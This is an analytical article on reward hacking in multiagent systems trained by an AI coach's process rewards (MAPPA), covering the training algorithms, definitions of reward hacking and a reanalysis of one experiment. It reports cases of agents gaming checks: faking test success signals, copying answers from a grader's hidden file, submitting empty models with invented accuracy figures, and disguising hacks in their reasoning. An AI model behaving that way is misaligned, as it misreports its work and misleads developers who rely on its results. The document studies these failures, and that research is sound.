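# Reward hacking when an AI coach trains a team of agents: how coach scores can rise while the team's success does not

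## How an AI coach trains a team of agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as writing text, running code, calling a search engine or saving a file for another program to use. Developers can put several agents together in a team, each with its own role and instructions, and often with its own weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. To improve the team, developers can have another language model, the coach, score every action each agent takes, and then adjust the agents so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The developers want the team to complete its task, and they use the coach's score as a proxy for that. Training can raise the score without making the team more successful. This is called reward hacking when the score rises because the agents exploit errors in it.

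### Outcome rewards and process rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is then adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A language model suits this method because it already works as a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An attempt is a long series of draws from those probabilities.

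The number is the reward, and it is the only information about the goal that training uses. It is hard to use by itself, because a reward of 0.7 is good if most attempts earn 0.4 and poor if most earn 0.9. Algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, an estimate of how much better than average the action was. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The model then makes new attempts with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

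The simplest reward is given once, at the end of an attempt, and is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This outcome reward works well where the answer can be checked against a known correct one, and it was enough to teach models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length about mathematics. But it doesn't show which parts of the attempt led to the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for working this out, a problem called credit assignment. Common algorithms avoid the problem by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is crude but tolerable for a single piece of mathematical reasoning. Agents produce much longer attempts, typically 10 to over 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens by Zhang's figures. If an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty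 as the mistake.

A process reward is a numerical score for a single step. In Zhang's account, scoring steps is a form of credit assignment because it divides responsibility for the final result among them. It is hard to decide where the scores should come from. A mathematician can often check whether one line of a derivation follows from the last. But whether a search query was a good idea depends on what the search returns, and whether a message to a colleague helped is a matter of judgement.

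Teams make this harder because each agent changes the situation the next one faces. Suppose the first agent in a chain fails to save a file, and the last agent crashes when it tries to open it. The error appears in the last agent's work, even though that agent did what it should. With an outcome reward, both agents get the same zero. Running a whole team through a task can also take minutes or hours, and an outcome reward provides only one number for the whole run.

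### MAPPA's two teams and their coach

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) proposed the coach to solve both problems. Their method, MAPPA, trains a multiagent system with "per-action process rewards from AI feedback". They tested it on two teams of three agents. Each agent in a team starts as a copy of the same pretrained model and then trains separately, so that improving one cannot damage the skills of another.

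The first team solves competition math problems. A Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor can write and run Python code to compute or check it, and a Verifier reads their work and gives the final answer, which is the only one that counts. The system cuts off each agent's output, including its private reasoning, at about 4,000 tokens.

The other team builds predictive models for tasks from DSBench, a benchmark with 72 exercises in the style of the data-science competition site Kaggle. The Data Engineer cleans the raw data and saves the result, the Modeler trains a predictive model on it, and the Analyst applies the model to unseen cases and writes the predictions to a submission file. The agents depend on one another's files in a shared workspace.

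The coach is an off-the-shelf model that is not trained during the process. It is Gemini 2.5 Flash for mathematics and a stronger Gemini model for data science (2.5 Pro according to the paper's main text, 3 Pro according to its configuration table). For every action, the coach receives the agent's role and input, the action, and any tool output, including error messages. It replies with a written assessment and a score from 0 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found that whole-number ratings worked better than decimals, and suspect this is because "7 out of 10" is so common in the text language models learn from. Each assessment is a separate call, and the coach has no record of its earlier scores and is not told that its scores will change the agents' weights.

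Under the mathematics prompt, the coach judges how helpful an agent's output was to the team's success, given the agent's role and the information it had. The score therefore measures something other than success from the start, and an agent can score well in an attempt that fails. In one example from the paper, a Problem Solver working on a geometry problem made a false assumption, tested it against an example, dropped it, and then got stuck without an answer. The coach gave it 0.8 out of 1 and praised the self-correction. Scoring each step this way is a large part of the method's appeal, because a failed attempt still contains good steps to learn from, and a mathematics attempt yields roughly three to nine scores instead of one.

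The coach receives ground truth only when it scores the last action of the last agent, so it has to judge every earlier agent without it. When the coach scores the Verifier, it receives the correct answer and has to state whether the Verifier's answer matches. When it scores the Analyst, it receives measurements of how accurate the predictions were, and the prompt sets ceilings on the score. For instance, if a classifier separates the two classes barely better than chance, the Analyst can earn at most 3. The coach still decides the final score, using the ground truth as input.

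### Assigning blame for a missing file

*How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* (2026), the MAPPA project page, describes a failure in the data-science team. The Data Engineer has to save the processed training data and the processed test data, which goes in a file called X_test.pkl. Its tool output shows that it saved the training files but doesn't mention X_test.pkl. The Modeler needs only the training files, so it trains and saves a model. The Analyst then tries to load X_test.pkl, gets a file-not-found error, and produces no predictions.

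The coach compares what each agent had to deliver with what the tool outputs show it delivered. It gives the Data Engineer 3 out of 10 for the missing file and the Modeler 8. It gives the Analyst 6, reasoning that the Analyst tried to load the right file and was not at fault. An outcome reward would have given all three the same failing mark.

According to the project page, this needs no counterfactual reasoning, only a look at what each agent produced. That is true when the question is whether a file is missing, but much less so when it is whether the Data Engineer's choice of variables lowered the team's accuracy. Zhang argues that establishing that an action caused a result requires restoring the situation just before the action, trying an alternative, and comparing the outcomes. A judge's verdict remains a proxy until someone has calibrated it against such a test or an equivalent.

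Even in the easy case, the coach may not assign blame as reliably as the walk-through suggests. The coach prompt in Li and colleagues' paper tells the coach to trace blame upstream, but its scoring guide also gives a score of 2 to 3 to code that "crashed due to upstream failures". A coach that followed the guide exactly would score the blameless Analyst about as low as the Data Engineer.

### From scores to updates

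MAPPA turns the scores into updates with an algorithm called REINFORCE++, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented in *REINFORCE++*. The first step subtracts a penalty from the coach's score:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{coach}} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $t$ numbers an agent's actions, and $r_t^{\text{coach}}$ is the coach's score for action $t$, between 0 and 1. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised, and in MAPPA it is 0.01. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation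 of a reward model, so the update rule includes one mild defence against reward hacking.

Next, the algorithm adds up the rewards from the current action onwards:

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

An action thus gets credit for what it earned and for everything the same agent earned afterwards, with no discount for delay. Finally, the algorithm normalises these sums over the whole batch:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

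where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the sums in the batch, with every agent and every task pooled together. The result, $\hat{A}_t$, is the advantage. A positive value makes the action more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update by removing the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its previous value.

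If an agent performs three actions and the coach scores each 5 out of 10, or 0.5, the sums of scores from each action onward are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, ignoring the penalty. If the batch has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages are +1, 0 and −1. Training encourages the first action and discourages the last, even though the coach scored them equally, because more scored actions followed the first. Some older algorithms correct for this by training a second network, a critic, to predict the reward still to come. REINFORCE++ omits the critic to save memory and computation.

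According to the paper's appendix, rewards also flow back only "within each agent's trajectory", so the Analyst's final score never enters the Data Engineer's sum. Since ground truth informs only the last agent's last score, the measured result of the task has only a slight effect on the upstream agents, through the batch's shared mean and standard deviation. What they learn depends almost entirely on whether the coach judges their work correctly.

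### Comparing across the batch or within the task

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular alternative to the training method MAPPA uses. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is $r_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because every attempt in the group answers the same question, none gains an advantage from the question being easy.

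Li and colleagues rejected GRPO because it compares an agent's attempts with one another, and in a team those attempts do not start from the same input. In two attempts at one mathematics problem, the Problem Solver writes two different drafts, so the Code Executor's scores reflect the quality of the draft it receives as well as its own skill. Freezing the upstream work and training each agent separately would avoid this, but it would take a separate round of attempts for every agent, and the agents could no longer adapt to one another. The objection to GRPO is sound for the later agents but does not apply to the Problem Solver, which reads the same problem each time.

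GRPO also tends to take more compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run it with far more attempts per question than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing those attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. MAPPA makes two per task, and the GRPO formula breaks down with a group of two because it always gives the better attempt the same positive value and the worse one the same negative value, however much their scores differ.

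Hu and colleagues give their own reasons for avoiding small groups. When all the attempts at a question earn nearly the same reward, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages become extremely large. They also found that GRPO overfits. After training on only 30 competition problems, their GRPO model solved 95% of those and none of the next year's on a single try, while the version with batch-wide normalisation solved 71% and 2.5%. But their argument for the batch-wide mean assumes batches of about 1,024 or more, large enough for the statistics to be stable. A MAPPA batch holds 64 attempts in mathematics and 32 in data science, each with a few scored actions.

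Normalising scores across the whole batch biases training if the coach scores one kind of task more generously than another. Actions on the favoured tasks then come out above average, and training reinforces them. GRPO avoids this bias by comparing scores only within the same task.

Differences between agents matter too, as Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dr. MAS*. When agents with different typical rewards share one baseline, the size of agent $k$'s updates grows with

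$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that agent's own mean and standard deviation. An agent whose rewards sit far from the common mean gets oversized updates, and training becomes unstable. In one of their experiments, a three-agent search team trained with a shared baseline learned to avoid calling its search agent altogether and averaged 28.0% on question-answering tests. With a separate baseline for each agent it reached 43.8%. Feng and colleagues worked with GRPO and a single outcome reward, so the figures do not transfer to MAPPA. The mechanism may well. MAPPA's data-science agents have limits of three, five and two turns, and sums over different numbers of actions will differ in size even when the coach scores all three agents alike.

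### What the coaching achieved in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained the mathematics team on 512 past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They tested it on the 30 AIME problems of 2025 and on 32 problems from the somewhat easier American Mathematics Competition (AMC). They did this with two different starting models.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
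|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% | +17.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% | +7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% | +17.5 |

The gains shrank to 3.9 points on AMC and 5.8 on AIME in a harder version where each agent could read only the previous agent's output. The data-science team also improved, though not on every kind of task throughout the run.

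These numbers call for some caution because each comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The researchers also tested the team every four steps in a run of about a hundred and reported the best result for each test, which they acknowledge "may introduce optimistic bias". The tests are also small: with four attempts at each of 30 problems, the five-point gain on AIME is six more correct answers out of 120, and picking the best of about two dozen checkpoints could plausibly produce much of that. The 17.5-point gain is 21 more correct answers, which is much harder to explain away. The paper includes no comparison team trained on the final answer alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from scoring every action.

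In mathematics, the team's success rose with coaching, at least up to the best checkpoint. Li and colleagues do not expect this to hold automatically in teams of dozens of agents with longer tasks. They name reward hacking as a key challenge for such systems and warn that "coach-assigned scores may improve while overall system success stagnates or declines".

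## What counts as reward hacking, and what only looks like it

Li and colleagues warn of both stagnation and decline, but neither proves that the agents are exploiting the coach. The team may have reached the limit of its ability, or the test may be too small to show an improvement. To separate these cases, researchers need a definition of reward hacking that they can check against data, but existing definitions disagree about some of the cases.

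### Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, a problem the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A coach's score may closely track the quality of what agents ordinarily do, but stop tracking it once training favours whatever scores highest.

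El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error, and study the options with the highest measured values. They call the law weak when increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Which form appears depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the link between measure and goal fades extremely slowly. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest measurements come mainly from error, and further optimisation harms the goal. A coach that scores from 0 to 10 cannot make arbitrarily large errors, so these theorems don't carry over directly, but the two forms match the stagnation and decline in the warning.

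*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in the design of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing basketball players by height alone selects some tall players who are not good. In the extremal form, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the earlier correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, something else produces both the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against learned rewards, gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In the adversarial form, the policy manipulates the measure.

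### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the total true reward. For a coached team, $\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies together, the proxy is the coach's scores, and the true reward is the success rate. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

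$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it earns a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

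Hackability is a property of two reward functions, and a training run may never find the change of policy that raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that it doesn't show whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Other unhackable proxies exist when the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case. Since training adjusts a language model's probabilities in very small steps, almost any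 realistic coach is probably hackable in this sense, so we learn little about a particular run by calling its coach hackable. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some tolerance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie their definition to what training actually produces. They begin with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. This excludes absurd cases such as rewarding the exact opposite of the goal, where training does damage but nobody would say that it had hacked a reasonable measure. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy, does worse than the base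 policy by the true reward:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold for reward hacking at the base policy's true reward, because a mediocre result need not be hacking. Below that level, the developers would have done better not to train. One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for commute time there, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal driving. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

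### Where the formal definitions part

For a coached team, the natural base policy is the team before training. Suppose an agent can handle a task in one of three ways, and the starting team mixes them as follows:

| Behaviour | Share before training | Coach score (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 0.3 | 20% |
| Careful check | 40% | 0.7 | 80% |
| Polished but shallow answer | 10% | 0.9 | 50% |

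The starting team succeeds 47% of the time, and across its behaviour the coach's scores correlate with success at about 0.85. The score is therefore a good proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' test. After training that fully maximises the score, the team gives polished answers every time and succeeds 50% of the time. This is not reward hacking under their definition, because success is still above 47%. The proxy is nevertheless hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because switching from careful checks to polished answers raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers success from 80% to 50%.

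If polished answers succeed only 30% of the time, the definitions from Skalse and colleagues and from Laidlaw and colleagues both count the result as reward hacking. The starting team now succeeds 45% of the time, and the correlation between the coach's scores and success is still about 0.72, but fully optimising the coach's score lowers success to 30%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two.

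The disagreement matters for runs that improve and then deteriorate. In the original example, the team might first learn to check carefully and reach nearly 80%, then shift towards polish and drop to 50%. Skalse and colleagues describe it as typical of reward hacking for the true reward to rise with the proxy and then fall. The other definition would not count this run as reward hacking if the starting team were the base policy. Developers could instead use the best checkpoint as the base policy, provided the scores still correlate with success at that checkpoint.

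### Two working definitions

An experimenter cannot inspect every possible policy. Two recent studies use definitions that researchers can compute from the outputs of a training run.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, count it as reward hacking when an AI judge's agreement with ground truth falls during training. Their tasks are mathematics problems with known answers, so every verdict is either right or wrong. They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

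$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and $b$ the number it rejects. For wrong answers, $c$ is the number it accepts and $d$ the number it rejects. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because if 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time.

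But this agreement can fall while the team improves. Suppose that before training, 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 45 of those and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. After training, 80 are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, because the remaining mistakes are subtler. The coefficient drops from 0.70 to 0.42. It should therefore be reported with the success rate, as Kenton and colleagues do. For a coach that gives scores instead of verdicts, the equivalent measure is the correlation between scores and success across attempts.

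Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, label individual outputs. In training, they reward programs that pass an ordinary test system, which a program can fool, for example by shutting it down with a success signal before any failure is recorded. A stricter evaluator, which is not used in training, calls the program directly and compares its results with the expected ones. An output is a confirmed hack if it passes the ordinary test system, fails the stricter evaluator and contains a known exploit. No single condition is enough, because exploit code may never run or may be unnecessary in a program that is correct anyway, and the stricter evaluator may fail a program for unrelated reasons, such as a formatting difference.

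This criterion produces few false accusations but misses exploits that are not on the list, such as when some of the trained models wrote the expected test results directly into their programs. The criterion also exempts any cheat that arrives at the right answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to search a large log file for certain records but found a hidden file made for the grader and copied the answers from it. The paper records the run as both correct and exploitative. Such a run is reward hacking in the formal sense if the true reward is for being able to search logs, because the proxy overstated what the agent had done, but not if developers want only the right records.

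### Whether stagnation counts

Under the formal definitions, a coach score that rises while the team's success rate stays flat is not enough to count as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if it can rise while the true reward falls, and they point out that even an unhackable proxy can rise while the true reward stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues require the true reward to fall below that of the base policy, which has not happened if the team's success rate ends where it began.

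That verdict is odd when success starts near zero and can barely fall. In one experiment, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues saw the pass rate on the training evaluator climb while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. The gain came from cheating, but true performance had not declined. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded it only for the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. They treat this as reward hacking even though accuracy rose slightly.

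The strict-evaluator criterion still works here because it applies to single outputs, not to the overall success rate. Whether the judge-agreement definition applies depends on why the scores rose. Suppose half of the answers are correct both before and after training, but the judge accepts more answers afterwards. If the judge is accepting more wrong answers, agreement falls and the definition applies. If it is accepting correct answers it used to reject, perhaps because the agent now explains them better, agreement rises and nothing has gone wrong.

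For coached teams, the definition of reward hacking should cover stagnation as well as decline, because developers who pay for training that achieves nothing have a problem too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, defines reward hacking as a policy improving the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. This definition covers stagnation, but only with evidence of exploitation, since a flat success rate has many other possible causes.

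### Whether the agent has to know

None of these definitions requires an agent to know it is cheating, although the word "hacking" suggests that it does. They refer to rewards, policies, outputs and test results, and would apply equally to a system with no beliefs or aims. One example from Skalse and colleagues is an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

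Training alone can produce the exploitation, even if the agent does not know that a coach exists. If an agent happens to write something that the coach overrates, the update makes similar outputs more likely. Li and colleagues' prompts for the mathematics team describe the team's goal but do not mention a coach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the effect in models that its authors judged too weak for adversarial strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that a reward-hacking agent is often optimising its objective exactly as its designers wrote it.

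Some of the confusion comes from using "reward hacking" for two different things. The LessWrong forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, for instance by tampering with tests. Either can happen without the other. A reward model that slightly favours the word "genuinely" can teach a model to overuse it without any cheating. A model can also learn to cheat from documents about cheating, without being rewarded for it. When coach scores rise but results do not improve, the agents are exploiting a flawed training reward. Establishing this requires examining the reward as well as the agents' behaviour.

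An agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of awareness. Thaman found that agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' main experiment, two of the four trained models left the hack out of their reasoning or disguised it almost every time. A definition that required a stated intention to cheat would have missed nearly all of these two models' hacks.

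An agent's awareness of its coach may still affect how reward hacking develops, because an agent that reasons about the coach could deliberately search for weaknesses in its scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the trends it measured may break down once models can do this.

### Five look-alikes

**Chance.** Li and colleagues measured their data-science team's success on 24 attempts per checkpoint. If the true success rate is 60% and the attempts are independent, each measurement has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 14. An apparent fall of 8 points could easily be luck. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks are not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. The best checkpoint of a run was probably also somewhat lucky, so later ones will tend to look worse. Coach scores average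 over more actions and so produce a smoother curve, which can make the contrast between rising scores and falling success look more meaningful than it is. A chance decline will usually disappear when the same checkpoints are tested on more tasks and the training is repeated from different random starting points. For an 8-point fall to reach two standard errors, each checkpoint needs about 300 independent attempts.

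**Overfitting** occurs when a team gets better at its training tasks without improving on new ones, which can happen even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training and validation reward when they rewarded correct answers than when they used an AI judge. An overfitted team does solve more of its training tasks, so measuring true success on those tasks distinguishes overfitting from reward hacking, where the coach gives high scores to work that fails even on the training tasks.

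Overfitting is hard to distinguish from reward hacking when the training reward is a small set of tests. A program written to fit those tests both overfits to them and exploits their incompleteness, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures reward hacking by the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests. Weaker models have larger gaps, mainly because they do worse on the held-out tests, so a gap can reflect limited ability as well as exploitation.

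**A plateau at the limit of capacity.** Li and colleagues suggest that limited capacity is why their smaller mathematics model gained only 5 points on the harder competition. One check is to train an identical team on ground truth, as Kenton and colleagues did for comparison. If that team stalls at the same level, the limit lies in the model or the training method. If it keeps improving, the coach's scores are holding the other team back, though that team may not be exploiting them, since the scores may just be uninformative. When capacity is the limit, the coach's scores on failed attempts should level off along with the success rate, unless the failed work is getting better.

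Yao and colleagues point out that diverging curves cannot show whether training created a failure or the model had it from the start. They calculate the share of hacks among cases where the trained model earns a higher reward than the model it started from. If this share is higher than the share among all outputs, the reward gains are concentrated on hacks, which suggests that training is reinforcing them. A coached team's developers could make the same comparison task by task. The method's weakness is that Yao and colleagues relied on a larger language model to label the hacks, and that model can be wrong.

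A team may specialise, improving on some kinds of task and getting worse on others, so that its average success stays flat. Li and colleagues offer this explanation for their data-science run. Developers can check it by breaking down both scores and success by type of task. If the team has only specialised, the scores should rise where success rises and fall where it falls. A score that rises within one type of task while success on that type falls points to hacking. The two can also occur together, because a team may specialise in one kind of task when the coach scores it too generously. To test this, developers could make the coach equally generous to every kind of task and train again.

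**Partial progress.** When a team succeeds only if every agent does its part, one agent can improve long before the team's results show it. Suppose the Data Engineer prepares its files correctly 40% of the time, the Modeler succeeds on 90% of good files, and the Analyst finishes only 5% of the tasks that reach it in good order. The team then succeeds 1.8% of the time. If the Data Engineer doubles its rate to 80%, the team's success rate rises to 3.6%, a difference too small to detect in 24 attempts. The coach would still be right to raise the Data Engineer's scores. Developers can check whether the progress is real by replacing the Analyst with a reliable program. With a perfect substitute, the team's success rate would rise from 36% to 72% if the Data Engineer had improved, but would barely change if the coach had been rewarding work that only looked better.

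Checking that the intermediate files exist is not enough. In one of Thaman's episodes, an agent had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file and invented accuracy figures. Thaman's benchmark catches such cases by recomputing results from the underlying data.

Ruling out these alternatives supports a finding of hacking only by elimination. A more direct test is to remove the suspected error and see what changes. *EvalSafetyGap* lists the result of this test among the things a sound report of reward hacking should state. When Thaman removed access to the grader's hidden file, the agent in the log task actually did the search, and a set of similar fixes cut exploits across the benchmark by 88% without reducing task success. With a coach, developers could correct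 the scoring instructions, rescore the stored outputs, and resume training from the same checkpoint. If the inflated scores disappear and the team's success then begins to rise, the agents had very likely been exploiting the coach's error.

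## The data-science experiment behind the warning

Coach scores and team success appear to diverge in one of Li and colleagues' training runs. Their team of data-science agents got better at held-out tasks for eleven epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training tasks). Over the next ten, it got worse at classification while its average coach score kept rising slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit a coach that favoured regression tasks. They published enough figures to check this explanation, and most of it is weaker than it first appears.

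### The run

Li and colleagues trained three agents, each a copy of Qwen3-4B, on 64 tasks and held back six for testing. Four of the six were classification tasks, which involve predicting a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and two were regression tasks, which involve predicting a quantity, such as a price. The researchers updated the agents 84 times over 21 epochs and tested them after every second update.

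*DSBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, counts a modelling task as a success if the agent builds a model and produces a submission file without bugs within a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues' figures fit this definition, because they measure prediction quality separately. A file full of poor predictions therefore still counts as a success. In one basic failure, the Analyst tried to retrain the model instead of loading the one it was supposed to use, and its script relied on variables it had never defined. The coach gave that attempt 0.1 out of 1.

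The published descriptions of the run conflict on several points. The paper's text says the team attempted each held-out task twice per test, but the results table lists 16 classification and 8 regression attempts, or four per task. The project page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, also gives four. The reported percentages require four as well, because two attempts at each of the four classification tasks would allow only multiples of 12.5%, not the reported 43.8%.

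The documentation of the project's code, *MAPPA*, lists eight held-out tasks instead of six. Eight would fit the paper's total of 72 tasks better, since the other 64 plus six make only 70 (the benchmark has 74). The documentation also allows each agent four turns, while the paper sets the limits at three, five and two. Both set the run to 30 epochs, but the published results stop at 21. The documentation names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach, which matches the paper's main text but not its configuration table. The coach's identity matters here because one model may have a scoring bias that another lacks.

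### Scores and successes at three checkpoints

Li and colleagues report results from the start of the run, the checkpoint with the highest success rate, and the end. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. They do not report the mean of the three agents' scores.

| | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification successes | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
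| Regression successes | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| All successes | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Coach score, Data Engineer | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Coach score, Modeler | 4.55 | 5.28 | 5.10 |
| Coach score, Analyst | 5.56 | 7.24 | 7.17 |
| Mean of the three scores | 5.18 | 5.87 | 5.96 |

From epoch 11 to epoch 21, the mean score rises from 5.87 to 5.96 while successes fall from 16 to 14. This is the pattern in the warning, on a very small scale. The mean weights all agents equally. Weighting them by the paper's turn limits cuts the rise roughly in half, to 0.05 points out of 10.

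The whole rise in coach scores comes from the Data Engineer, whose score went up by 0.51. The Modeler's and the Analyst's scores slipped, and so did the team's success. The Data Engineer's score was lowest at epoch 11, when the team did best. The Data Engineer works furthest from the final result, and the coach scores it without any ground truth, so its score is more likely than the Analyst's to drift away from the team's success. With only three checkpoints, though, this pattern could easily be coincidence.

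### Raw and failure-penalised quality

Li and colleagues measure prediction quality in two ways. The raw figures average over successful attempts only. The failure-penalised figures, which they call "fair", also include failed attempts, giving each a fixed poor score of 0.5 for accuracy, 0 for F1, and 50% for the two error measures. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, so it is low when a classifier fails to detect a rare class. Both error measures are percentages of the range of the quantity being predicted, and one of them, root mean squared error (RMSE), gives large mistakes more weight.

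| Raw / failure-penalised | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.690 / 0.583 | 0.889 / 0.719 | 0.889 / 0.670 |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.288 / 0.126 | 0.309 / 0.174 | 0.263 / 0.115 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 7.1% / 23.2% | 6.9% / 12.3% | 5.7% / 11.2% |
| RMSE (lower is better) | 9.8% / 24.9% | 9.5% / 14.6% | 8.0% / 13.2% |

If $s$ is the success rate, each penalised figure is

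$$s \times \text{raw value} + (1 - s) \times \text{penalty}$$

For accuracy at epoch 11, that is 9/16 × 0.889 + 7/16 × 0.5, or 0.719. A penalised figure therefore combines the team's success rate with the quality of its predictions, and the success rate can have the larger effect. The quality gains of "up to 47%" in the paper's abstract refer to the fall in penalised mean absolute error from 23.2% to 12.3%. Nearly all of that fall comes from two more regression attempts reaching the end. If the raw error had stayed at 7.1%, those two attempts would still have brought the penalised figure down to 12.5%.

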